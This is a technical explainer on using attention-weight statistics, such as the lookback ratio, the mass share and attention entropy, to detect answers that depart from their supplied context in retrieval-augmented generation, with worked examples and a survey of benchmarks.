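# Attention statistics as training-free signs that an answer departs from its context

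## What is an unfaithful answer, and which parts of the attention map could reveal it?

A large language model can answer questions from a document in its input, such as a manual, a news article or a page of search results. When a search system picks the passages, engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Models invent fewer details when they have a relevant document, but they still add claims it doesn't contain and misstate claims it does. One way to catch these errors is to examine the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next step. The model already computes these weights as it writes, so a detector built on them would take little extra computation, and it might need no labelled examples.

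The context is the document or passages given to the model, and the response is the text the model has generated so far. An answer is unfaithful wherever the context contradicts it or does not support it.

### Faithfulness and truth

Suppose the context is a museum leaflet: "The museum opens at 10 am, Tuesday to Sunday. Admission costs 8 euros." A visitor asks when the museum opens and what it costs, and the model answers: "The museum opens at 10 am, Tuesday to Sunday. Admission costs 8 euros, and children enter free."

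The leaflet doesn't mention children, so that detail is unfaithful. It may still be true of the museum, but we can't tell from the leaflet. If the leaflet is also a year old and a ticket now costs 9 euros, the example covers all four combinations of faithful or unfaithful and true or false.

| | True of the museum | False of the museum |
|---|---|---|
| The leaflet supports it | "opens at 10 am" | "costs 8 euros" (the price has risen since) |
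| The leaflet does not support it | "children enter free", if the museum lets them in free | "children enter free", if the museum charges them |

A faithfulness detector should flag the answers in the bottom row and none in the top row, not even the stale price. Catching the stale price is up to a fact-checker or whoever maintains the leaflets. When there is no context, only the columns apply, and a false statement is a closed-book error.

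Papers use different names for this distinction. In *The HalluRAG Dataset*, Ridder and Schilling (2024) call a statement that is not grounded in the supplied context a closed-domain hallucination, whether or not it is factually accurate. They call a statement an open-domain hallucination if it is not grounded in parametric knowledge, which is stored in the model's weights. *HalluScore* (2026) separates factuality from faithfulness, but its "context" is the role and question in the user's prompt. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use "contextual hallucination" only for cases where the input contains the correct facts and the model still gets them wrong, so the term does not cover the stale price.

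### The attention row

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model passes one vector per token through a stack of layers, each with multiple attention heads working in parallel. LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta used repeatedly in these experiments, has 1,024 heads, and the larger LLaMA-2-13B has 1,600.

At each position $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and it compares that query with a key vector $k_j$ from every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The comparison gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

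$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query vector. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and passes the result on. The weights $a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,i}$ form one attention row, and all the rows of one head form its attention map. With a thousand tokens of input, LLaMA-2-7B produces about a million weights for every token it writes, so any usable statistic has to discard nearly all of them.

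It is easy to be off by one when matching rows to response tokens. The model predicts each token from the vector at the last position it has processed, so the row that produces "children" belongs to the position before it, the word "and". The row at "children" exists only once that word is in place, and it helps to produce "enter". Chuang and colleagues therefore use a row for each response token that covers the context and the response tokens before it. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reads the row at the last token of the answer, which would help to produce whatever came after the answer. Both choices are legitimate, but they measure different things. The producing row is complete before the model picks a token, so it is the same for every word the model might have picked. This is why Chuang and colleagues compare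 chunks of several tokens, never single candidates, when they use attention to steer generation.

### The segments of a row

A row covers the whole input, not just the document. The invented weights below show how one head might attend in the museum example when the model writes "8" and when it writes "children".

| Segment | Row that produces "8" | Row that produces "children" |
|---|---|---|
| First token (a marker that opens the input) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
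| Instructions ("answer from the leaflet only") | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Context (the leaflet) | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Question | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Response so far | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The first token often collects a large part of the weight whatever its content, and researchers call such a position an attention sink. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) examines sinks as a possible signal in their own right. They mostly interfere with a statistic about the document, because half the weight in each row here carries no information about the leaflet, and the result depends on whether the analyst drops that half and rescales the rest.

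Instructions and the question need their own labels because they are not evidence. If an analyst counts everything before the response as context, a head that attends mostly to the question will appear to attend to the document. The segments also don't always come in the order of the table. In the question-answering prompt of RAGTruth, a test set described below, the question comes first, followed by an instruction, three passages, and another instruction on what to write if the passages contain no answer. The notation in *Lookback Lens* has only two segments, context tokens and newly generated tokens, so everything else must be assigned to one of them or left out.

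### Two working hypotheses

One hypothesis, from Chuang and colleagues, is that contextual hallucinations go with a shift in attention from the supplied text towards the model's own words. The invented rows illustrate such a shift. For "8" the leaflet gets three times as much weight as the response (0.30 against 0.10), but for "children" it gets about half as much (0.12 against 0.25). Chuang and colleagues measure the shift in each head with the lookback ratio, which uses the average weight per token. The idea is plausible because a clause about free entry fits well after "Admission costs 8 euros, and", even without the leaflet.

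The other hypothesis is about how the weight is spread. The 0.12 on the leaflet might sit on a single word or be spread thinly over all of it. Attention entropy measures this spread, and Aiersilan reads a high value as diffuse attention and therefore unclear evidence. But *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, told to use only the context, writes "December" when the context does not contain that month. The attention behind that token has sharper peaks and more abrupt jumps than the attention behind a supported one. The safer hypothesis is therefore that unfaithful tokens spread their attention differently, not necessarily more widely.

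Qi and colleagues also show a hallucinated token and a supported token with identical lookback ratios in one head, and another such pair with equal entropy over the context in a different head. These pairs were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens, but they prove that neither measure alone can always tell a hallucinated token from a supported one. To address this, they propose measuring how sharply attention changes from one position to the next along the row.

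### How much supervision a detector has had

Testing a detector always requires labels, meaning judgments of whether a given passage is faithful. Detectors fall into three grades according to how far labels were also used in building them.

A score is training-free in the full sense if its designer used no labels to fit or choose any part of it. The heads, the layers, the averaging method and the sign (whether a high score means unfaithful or faithful) must all come from an argument made beforehand or from unlabeled data.

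In the middle grade, nobody fits a parameter, but labels decide which head, layer or sign to use. Aiersilan's entropy score belongs here because, although its formula has no trained weights, the reported figure is the best of three layers (first, middle and last). The first layer does best on HaluEval-QA, and the middle or last does best on the other data sets. Choosing among three layers is a small search, but among 1,024 heads, some useless ones will look good on a small labelled sample by luck. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, object that earlier detectors need heavy tuning to select heads and layers, and that the choice is specific to the model and data set.

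A detector's sign, which determines whether a high score means faithful or unfaithful, can also depend on labels. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tests simple detectors that compare the words of an answer with the words of its source. On HaluEval's questions and dialogues, wrong answers tend to overlap more with the source than correct ones do, contrary to what most people would guess, so the paper treats more overlap as evidence of an unfaithful answer. It fixes this sign in advance, but the choice relies on knowledge of this particular test set.

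The last grade is a classifier fitted to labels. *Lookback Lens* fits a logistic regression that takes the lookback ratio of every head as input and learns a weight for each from responses that GPT-4o had labelled. Qi and colleagues also fit a logistic regression for the baseline they call attention entropy. That row of their results doesn't measure the performance of raw entropy, because the classifier has learned from labels how much weight to give each head and with what sign.

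### AUROC

Most papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful item scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random scoring would get 0.5 on average. If a detector gives two unfaithful answers 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then 0.9 is higher than all three faithful scores and 0.4 is higher than two of them. The detector ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83.

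Reversing the sign of the same scores gives 0.17. Anyone who picks the sign after seeing the labels will therefore always report at least 0.5 on those labels, even if the scores are pure noise.

AUROC needs no threshold, which suits a training-free score because choosing one takes labels. But AUROC is unaffected by how rare the unfaithful items are. In the RAGTruth summaries that Qi and colleagues use, only 5.3% of response tokens are hallucinated. A detector that catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the others would be respectable by AUROC, but in a thousand tokens it would raise about 37 correct alarms and 189 false ones. For this reason, *HaluNet* (2025) also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls as false alarms increase relative to correct ones.

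*Frequency-Aware Attention* scores single tokens, while *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores whole answers. Both use the RAGTruth corpus, but their figures measure different things and do not belong in one ranking.

### Three test sets

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has the most carefully made labels of the three. It contains 17,790 responses, collected by giving 2,965 inputs to six models, among them LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The tasks are question answering from three web passages, data-to-text writing (an overview of a restaurant or bar from structured records and customer reviews) and news summarisation. Two people independently marked the hallucinated stretches in every response. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of stretches, so the labels for testing a token-level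 detector are somewhat uncertain.

The annotators sorted errors into conflicts with the source and baseless additions, each either evident or subtle:

- Evident conflict: the source has most of the injured going to Kathmandu by road, and the response airlifts them.
- Subtle conflict: "disparaging" becomes "disqualified" in an account of trademark law.
- Evident baseless information: a restaurant that offers takeaway acquires a delivery service.
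- Subtle baseless information: an "amazing happy hour" acquires the hours of 4 pm to 7 pm.

Baseless additions are the more common type. Unsupported details that may well be true still count as hallucinations. They have a separate tag and make up 13.5% of the marked spans. They belong in the lower left cell of the museum table, and a detector that flags them is working correctly.

About 43% of all RAGTruth responses contain an error, as do nearly 69% of the data-to-text responses. In question answering and summarisation, the errors cluster towards the end of the response. This is a potential problem when a score compares attention weight on the context with weight on the response. The response grows as the model writes and has more positions that can receive weight, so such a score could do fairly well just by detecting how far into the response the model is.

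Ridder and Schilling built HalluRAG from sentences in Wikipedia articles newer than 22 February 2024, so that the models they tested could not have learned the answers in training. GPT-4o wrote a question about each sentence. They gave every question to the model (LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B or Mistral-7B) twice, once with the right passage and once with an unrelated one, where the faithful response is to admit that the answer is missing. GPT-4o then labelled 19,731 response sentences by answering four yes-or-no questions about each, and it matched human labels on 97.8% of a sample of 274. A token-level score on HalluRAG presumably gives every token the label of its sentence, even if the word itself is harmless. Yeh and colleagues use only the answerable prompts, a subset that is easier to interpret.

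In both corpora a detector can use the attention of the model that wrote the response, except for RAGTruth's GPT-4 responses, because outsiders cannot see that model's attention. The usual method is teacher forcing, in which the analyst feeds the finished response back through a model token by token and records the attention weights. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) points out that this model need not be the one that wrote the response, so another model can score the GPT-4 responses. But the attention weights of a model that only read the response may not contain signs of what went wrong during writing.

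*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) built HaluEval-QA from 10,000 questions in an existing data set, HotpotQA, which supplied the supporting passages and correct answers. ChatGPT was instructed to write plausible wrong answers and then select the most convincing one. The answers are labelled by how they were produced, not by hand. Papers that report results on HaluEval-QA can run quite different experiments. Aiersilan feeds both stored answers to the tested model, which wrote neither, whereas in *CHORD* (2026) the tested model writes its own answer and never sees the stored wrong one.

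The stored pairs are also poorly suited to attention statistics in one respect. A demonstration in the instruction to ChatGPT pairs the correct answer "U.S. Highway 60" with the wrong answer "U.S. Highway 70". The two inputs are identical up to "Highway", so the attention row that produces the first differing token is the same for both, and no statistic of that row can separate them. The row Aiersilan uses, at the last answer token, differs between the two.

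The instruction also lets the wrong answer run about five words longer than the right one. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that hallucinated answers are longer both in HaluEval and in the paper's main data sets, where length alone often detects them as well as far more elaborate methods do. Niu and colleagues warn that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones. According to the survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a test on supplied responses shows only that a detector finds errors under that sampling scheme. In HaluEval-QA's stored answers, those are errors that ChatGPT made on request.

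## How is the share of attention on the context calculated?

Two formulas are in common use, and both compare the attention weight on the context with the weight on the response. One sums the weight on each side. The other averages it per token, so its result also depends on the lengths of the context and the response. On the same attention row, the first can give 0.71 and the second 0.024.

### Total weight and weight per token

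Take one head and the row that produces one response token. Let $W_C$ be the total weight on the $N$ context tokens, and $W_R$ the total weight on the $n$ response tokens written so far. The mass share uses the totals:

$$M = \frac{W_C}{W_C + W_R}$$

The lookback ratio of Chuang and colleagues uses the mean weight per token:

$$LR = \frac{W_C/N}{W_C/N + W_R/n}$$

Both lie between 0 and 1, and for a single head neither has any parameter to fit.

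Suppose a head puts 0.50 of its weight on a document of 1,000 tokens, 0.20 on 10 response tokens and the remaining 0.30 on the first token of the input, which belongs to neither. The mass share is 0.50/0.70, or 0.71. The lookback ratio uses the mean weight per token, which is 0.0005 for the context and 0.02 for the response, so the ratio is 0.0005/0.0205, or 0.024. If the response grows to 100 tokens while the three weights stay the same, the ratio rises about eightfold to 0.20, because the mean weight per response token falls to 0.002.

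| Context tokens | Response tokens so far | Mass share | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A little algebra shows where the difference comes from:

$$\frac{LR}{1-LR} = \frac{n}{N} \cdot \frac{W_C}{W_R}$$

The mass share depends only on the second factor. The first factor is set by the lengths of the document and the response, so a lookback ratio of 0.024 means little without them. When the document and the response are equally long, the lookback ratio equals the mass share.

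Averaging removes the effect of length if a head spreads its weight evenly over every token. The lookback ratio would then be 0.5 at any length, whereas the mass share for a 1,000-token document would fall from 0.99 to 0.91 as the response grew from 10 tokens to 100. The mass share does not depend on length if a head instead divides its weight between document and response in fixed proportions. There is no reason to expect real heads to do exactly either. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), a study of attention to the supplied passage, describes the weight on the passage as falling while the response grows, because the head has more tokens to cover. If the response gains weight relative to the document, but more slowly than it gains length, the mass share falls over the answer and the lookback ratio rises.

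### Early and late tokens, short and long documents

These drifts matter because errors in RAGTruth's question answering and summaries cluster towards the end of the response, so a statistic that drifts down can seem better at detecting errors than it is. The lookback ratio has the opposite problem because it drifts up. Suppose that by token 100 the head's weight on the document, relative to the response, has halved. The lookback ratio is then 0.11, against 0.024 near the start, so the later token scores more than four times higher even though its relative weight on the document is lower.

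A fair comparison therefore uses tokens at similar positions, in responses to documents of similar length. A pooled AUROC over all tokens also compares tokens at very different positions, such as token 5 of one answer and token 150 of another. A simple check is to score every token by its position alone and compare the resulting AUROC with the one from attention.

Document length causes the same problem between answers. If a search system adds nine irrelevant 100-token passages to one relevant 100-token passage, and the head gives the new passages no weight, the lookback ratio at the tenth response token drops from 0.20 to 0.024, while the mass share does not change. Anyone who compares lookback ratios between a short-document task and a long-document task, or sets one threshold for both, is largely comparing document lengths.

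Late tokens can also draw on the document indirectly, through earlier answer tokens, and no correction for length accounts for this. Once the model has written "Admission costs 8 euros", it can work out the price for a family of three from that sentence without going back to the leaflet. The token giving that price may have a low context share and still be faithful. *CORTEX* (2026), a supervised detector for retrieval-augmented generation, runs the same answer with and without the retrieved documents and records how each answer token's internal representation changes. It uses attention to separate a token's direct sensitivity to the documents from influence that arrived through preceding answer tokens.

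### The first token, the instructions and several passages

At the first response token there is no earlier response text, so the lookback ratio divides zero by zero, and the mass share equals 1 for every head that gives the document any weight. The analyst has to skip the token or assign it a value. If the whole answer is a single token, such as "8", skipping it leaves nothing to score. Values for the next few tokens are also unreliable because the mean over the response covers only one or two positions.

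The row at the token itself avoids the division by zero because it already includes that token as part of the response. Matys and colleagues use this later row for a different reason, arguing that the producing row gives each token the features of the token before it.

Instructions and questions cause a larger difference. Take the invented museum rows again, with 0.30 on the leaflet and 0.10 on the response for "8", and 0.12 and 0.25 for "children". Here are three ways to score them:

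| What counts as context | "8" | "children" |
|---|---|---|
| The leaflet, set against the response (mass share) | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Everything before the response, set against the response | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| The leaflet's weight alone, with no comparison | 0.30 | 0.12 |

In the second line, the context and the response together make up the whole row, so the score is one minus the weight on the response. The original lookback ratio is calculated this way, but with means instead of totals. Matys and colleagues describe it as covering the entire prompt, including the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top) and the question. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and Volkswagen, describe it the same way in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*.

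Geissler and colleagues also deal with several retrieved passages, which a single context share lumps together. In the question-answering data of Chuang and colleagues, for example, each prompt had three documents, with the one that contained the answer in the middle and an irrelevant one on either side. A head that attends only to an irrelevant document gets the same lookback ratio as a head that attends only to the right one. Geissler and colleagues compute one ratio per passage $c_i$ instead:

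$$LR(c_i) = \frac{K \cdot A(c_i)}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{output})}$$

Here $A$ is the mean weight per token in a segment and $K$ is the number of passages, ten in their experiments. They intend to exclude the preamble and the question from the measure. The numerator does exclude them, but the paper defines the context in the denominator to include both. The stated range of 0 to 1 is also wrong, since the formula gives 5 with perfectly even attention and ten passages. They later rescale the values within each sample, which hides the range problem but also makes each value relative to the rest of its sample.

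They then fitted two logistic regressions to predict whether an answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with its passages, using labels from GPT-3.5. One used the ratio for each passage and the other used the ratio for the full prompt. The full-prompt regression did better by up to 12%, with a best test AUROC of 0.82 against 0.77 for the per-passage regression. When they averaged the ten passage ratios, still leaving out the preamble and question, the test AUROC never exceeded 0.77, so the extra accuracy came from attention to those two parts of the prompt.

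Geissler and colleagues still recommend the less accurate version. They suspect that the full-prompt classifier learned which types of question tend to get wrong answers, such as questions about finance. Their data allow this explanation. In one of the four groups of data sets they trained on, the share of consistent answers after they filtered the passages ranged from about 50% on a set of financial questions to 78% on another set. They didn't test the explanation directly, though, and how a head attends to the question may also carry real information about the answer. A score without fitted weights can't learn such shortcuts from labels, but it can still be skewed by domain if questions in one domain draw more attention than questions in another.

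### Attention sinks

Because each row of attention weights must sum to one, a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, very often on the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces this to the order of processing. Every later position can attend to the first token, but the first token can attend only to itself, so attention never adds information from the rest of the text to it. This makes it a stable place for surplus weight, and absorbing that weight may also keep the model from mixing information between tokens too fast.

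High weight on such a position is weak evidence of where information came from. A head passes on the value vector multiplied by the weight, and *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) finds that the value vectors of the sink token vary much less than those of other tokens. A head with half its weight on the sink therefore receives nearly the same contribution from it each time. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews the earlier view that a sink is an implicit "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing, and a recent argument that it holds structured, global information that shapes the output. Even if the second view is right, a first token that never receives anything from later text cannot hold a fact from the leaflet.

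The weight on the sink varies from head to head. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *Surgery* (2026) shows a head in layer 32 with a strong sink and a head in layer 1 with a weak one. The table below compares two such heads, using invented weights, at a point where the document has 1,000 tokens and the response has 10. Both heads split their remaining weight between document and response in the same proportion.

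| | Head with a weak sink | Head with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on first token / document / response | 0.30 / 0.50 / 0.20 | 0.93 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Document weight alone | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Mass share, sink left out | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mass share, sink counted as context | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Lookback ratio, sink left out | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Lookback ratio, sink counted as context | 0.038 | 0.33 |

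Counting the sink as context is the worst option. It raises the second head's lookback ratio more than thirteenfold, so this almost idle head appears to be the one that attends to the source. The ratio then partly measures how idle the head is. The sink is counted by default whenever the analyst treats the whole prompt as context, because the prompt includes the first token.

Leaving out the sink and rescaling also has a drawback, since it can magnify small shifts in attention. The second head has only 0.07 of its weight on the document and response together, but its mass share counts as much as the first head's. Moving just 0.02 of its weight from document to response would lower its mass share from 0.71 to 0.43. The document weight alone avoids this magnification, but it falls whenever the sink gains weight, even if the head's preference for document over response is unchanged. *Dynamic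 Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rescales within the document alone to remove noise from sinks. This gives the relative weight of each document token but drops the comparison with the response.

Deleting the first position does not always remove the sink, because sinks can occur elsewhere. *Surgery* defines a sink as the token that collects the most weight from the others. In an experiment in *Attention Needs to Focus*, researchers inserted a fixed token at a chosen position during training. The inserted token became the sink when it was near the beginning, for instance at position 2, but when it was at about position 16 or later, the first token was the sink. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes sinks that move and often fall on mask tokens or white space in diffusion language models, which do not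 write strictly from left to right. If the document comes first in the prompt, with no opening marker before it, the sink may be the document's first word.

Sinks also depend on model design. *One Token Is Enough* notes that gated attention, which adds an explicit control on how much a head passes on, can suppress them. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a separate learnable sink so that heads would not need to use a real token. It absorbed much of the weight in some heads, but in others the first token stayed the main sink, and the final model omits the learnable sink. A rule for handling sinks that works on one model therefore needs checking on the next. The check requires no labels, since an analyst can average the attention rows over many unrelated inputs and look for positions that collect weight every time.

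### From weights to a score for the answer

The steps from a finished answer to a number are much the same in all these methods.

1. Feed the prompt and the response through the model and keep the attention rows for the response tokens.
2. Mark every position as instructions, context, question, response or sink.
3. For each response token and each head, compute the mass share or the lookback ratio.
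4. Average each head's values over a span of tokens. Chuang and colleagues, like Matys and colleagues, use overlapping windows of eight tokens and label a window as hallucinated if any token in it is.
5. Combine the heads into one value per span.
6. Combine the spans into one value for the answer, if the application needs one.

The attention weights cannot always be extracted. Matys and colleagues point out that flash attention, a fast way of computing attention, does not make them available. They also limited their inputs to 4,096 tokens because some models use a sliding window that prevents extracting the weights over the whole passage.

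The order of dividing and averaging changes the result. Suppose one token puts 0.50 of its attention on the document and 0.20 on the response, and the next puts 0.02 and 0.06, with the rest on the sink. Their mass shares are 0.71 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.48. Adding up the weights before dividing gives 0.67 instead, because the first token has less weight on the sink and so dominates the sums. Chuang and colleagues and Geissler and colleagues both divide first, so that every token counts equally.

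Methods usually use labels to decide how to combine the heads. A plain average needs no labels, but it treats a high value as meaning the same thing in every head, whereas the *Lookback Lens* classifier gives some heads positive weights and others negative ones. An analyst also can't simply copy a good set of heads from one model to another. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaMA-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and heads, on a hallucinated token from RAGTruth's data-to-text task. The two models' values at matching positions in the grid of heads were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.04). At layer 30, head 13, the value was near its maximum in one model and close to zero in the other.

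For the last step, *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists several options: pool all tokens, use only the first or only the last, or flag the answer if any single token or window looks hallucinated. Pooling dilutes short errors. If 8 unfaithful tokens in a 200-token answer have a context share of 0.2 and the rest have 0.7, the mean is 0.68, close to the 0.7 of a clean answer. The lowest window, at 0.2, stands out clearly. But the minimum also depends on length, because a longer answer has more windows and is more likely to contain a low one by chance.

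### AggTruth

*AggTruth* starts from the hypothesis that attention to the supplied passage could be enough to detect hallucinations, and uses only the weight on that passage. Matys and colleagues, at Wrocław Tech, tried four ways to reduce that part of the row to one number per head:

- Sum adds up the weights on the passage, with no rescaling. This is the "leaflet's weight alone" of the museum table.
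- CosSim takes the head's weights over the passage as a vector and averages its cosine similarity with the vectors of the other heads in the layer. The idea is that heads become alike when the model has no clear focus.
- Entropy measures how spread out the weights are, after adding one extra entry for all the weight that falls outside the passage.
- JS-Div compares the head's distribution with the average distribution of its layer, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions.

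Because Sum tends to fall as the response grows, they also propose another input to the detector, the passage's length as a percentage of the total input at that point. Unlike the formula for Sum, the detector requires labels. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated tokens, and a logistic regression learned a weight for each head. In a check on 75 samples, GPT-4o and a human expert agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, which is good but leaves some noise in the labels.

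The test covered LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Phi-3.5-mini and a compressed version of Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered 1,535 questions from Natural Questions and 896 from HotPotQA, and summarised 1,000 articles each from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. The researchers trained on one question set or one summary set and tested on the other three sets. They compared their method with the lookback ratio only on LLaMA-2, since the published code is hard to adapt to other models. The AUROC values on windows of eight tokens were:

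| Trained on | Detector | HotPotQA | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Lookback ratio, retrained | 0.752 | 0.643 | 0.681 | |
| | Sum, all heads | 0.727 | 0.582 | 0.697 | |
| | Sum, selected heads | 0.723 | 0.670 | 0.710 | |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Lookback ratio, retrained | 0.523 | 0.700 | | 0.521 |
| | Sum, all heads | 0.722 | 0.705 | | 0.660 |
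| | Sum, selected heads | 0.724 | 0.706 | | 0.660 |

The main comparison in *AggTruth* uses the results with selected heads. Matys and colleagues tried several selection rules and reported the one with the smallest average shortfall on the three test sets, so the choice depended partly on test labels. Head selection matters a lot for the detector trained on questions. With all heads, Sum scores below the lookback ratio on HotPotQA and XSum and slightly above it on CNN/Daily Mail.

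When the detector trained on summaries is applied to questions, the lookback ratio is barely better than chance, whereas Sum reaches 0.72 with selection and 0.66 without. That difference is large and doesn't depend on the choice of heads. Its cause is less clear, because Sum differs from the lookback ratio in several ways at once. Sum leaves out the instructions and question, doesn't average per token and doesn't compare the context with the response. *AggTruth* also argues for a different row and adds the length input.

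This seems to contradict Geissler and colleagues, who gained accuracy by including the instructions and question, but a difference in tasks may explain both results. Geissler and colleagues used only question-answering data sets, so patterns of attention to the surrounding prompt could carry over from one group to the next. *AggTruth* moved between summarising and answering questions, which need different prompts, so what the classifier had learned about attention to the old instructions would no longer apply. If so, including the instructions helps only when the prompts stay similar.

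On the other three models, the variants Matys and colleagues put forward (JS-Div for Llama-3.1 and Phi-3.5, Sum for Gemma-2) scored between 0.61 and 0.85, depending on the model and test set. They recommend Sum as the default because it is the fastest to compute, the easiest to explain and the most stable overall.

They also compared each head's mean Sum on hallucinated and clean examples. For most data sets and models, Sum was higher on the clean ones, and in some data sets this held for almost all heads. A plain average of Sum over heads might therefore help detect hallucinations without a classifier, but they don't report how well it would work. The comparison didn't control for position. Sum falls over the course of a response, so if errors come late, part of the gap would appear even if attention had nothing to do with faithfulness.

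### One name for several quantities

"Lookback ratio" can refer to the original measure, the version for each passage, or a set of four numbers per head used in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026). This last method averages the attention weight per token in the system prompt, the question, the phrase that prompts the answer and the response so far, then rescales the four averages to sum to one. The tested models answered trivia and exam questions with no document supplied, so the numbers can't measure attention to a context, and the detector is meant to find closed-book errors.

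Wang and colleagues' "attention lookback ratio" differs even more. It divides the weight on all previous tokens by the weight on all tokens. In a model that can't attend to future tokens, this equals one minus the current token's weight on itself.

| Work | What the ratio measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Mean weight per prompt token | Mean weight per response token |
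| Geissler and colleagues | Mean weight per token of one passage, times the number of passages | Mean weights of the whole prompt and of the response |
| *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* | Mean weight per token in each of four segments | The sum of the four means |
| Wang and colleagues | Weight on all earlier tokens | The whole row |

If a head shifts its weight from the leaflet to the response's earlier words, the first two ratios fall and the last stays the same. Wang and colleagues find that their ratio is higher for faithful than for hallucinated output on CNN/Daily Mail, but does not separate the two on HaluEval. Neither result is evidence for or against the context share, because their ratio treats the document and the response alike and so cannot detect a shift between them.

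## What does attention entropy measure, and which way should it point?

The context share is the same whether a head focuses on one word of the document or spreads its weight over all of it. Attention entropy differs between the two cases. Researchers disagree about whether high or low entropy indicates an unsupported statement, and there are measurements supporting each view. The disagreement comes partly from real differences between models and partly from computing entropy over different parts of the attention row.

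### The entropy of one row

For a row of weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that sum to one, the Shannon entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \ln a_j$$

where a weight of zero contributes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when every token has the same weight.

An attention row over eight tokens might give one token a weight of 0.93 and the other seven 0.01 each. The large weight contributes 0.07 nats to the entropy and the seven small ones contribute 0.32 together, for a total of 0.39. If every token instead has a weight of 0.125, the entropy is $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, about 1.5 for the peaked row and 8 for the flat one.

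Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the weights, whereas the frequency-based features of Qi and colleagues do. The entropy would be 0.39 whether the 0.93 fell on the price, the word "the" or a comma, so it can't show whether a head is attending to the right place.

Entropy also depends on length. A uniform row has an entropy of 4.61 nats over 100 tokens and 6.91 over 1,000. In a peaked row, if one token keeps its 0.93 but the remaining 0.07 is spread over 999 tokens instead of seven, the entropy nearly doubles, from 0.39 to 0.74.

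A common correction is to divide by $\ln n$, which puts every row on a scale from 0 to 1. The two eight-token rows then score 0.19 and 1. Another option is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a uniform row, which measures how far the weights are from equal. Over $T$ positions it reduces to entropy with the sign reversed and a length term added:

$$D_{KL}(a \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j \ln \frac{a_j}{1/T} = \ln T - H$$

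For the eight-token rows the divergence is 1.69 and 0. Neither correction removes the effect of length in general. Suppose a head always divides its weight evenly among ten tokens, however long the input is:

| Tokens in the row | Entropy | Entropy divided by $\ln n$ | Divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.33 | 4.61 |

Here the raw entropy is stable and both corrections drift. The reverse is true for a head that spreads its weight over everything. As with the lookback ratio, the right correction depends on how the head behaves, which varies between heads.

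### What the whole row mixes together

The entropy of a full row combines two different things. Let $W_s$ be the total weight on segment $s$, and let $H_s$ be the entropy within that segment after rescaling its weights to sum to one. Then

$$H = -\sum_s W_s \ln W_s + \sum_s W_s H_s$$

The first term is the entropy of attention across segments. The second is the average entropy within segments, weighted by each segment's share of attention.

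The head from the earlier example puts 0.50 of its attention on a document of 1,000 tokens, 0.20 on 10 response tokens and 0.30 on the first token. If it spreads its weight evenly within the document and within the response, its entropy is 4.94 nats. This is the sum of 1.03 from the division between segments, 3.45 from the document (0.50 × 6.91) and 0.46 from the response (0.20 × 2.30). If the head moves 0.20 of its attention from the document to the response, the three parts become 1.09, 2.07 and 0.92, and the entropy falls to 4.08.

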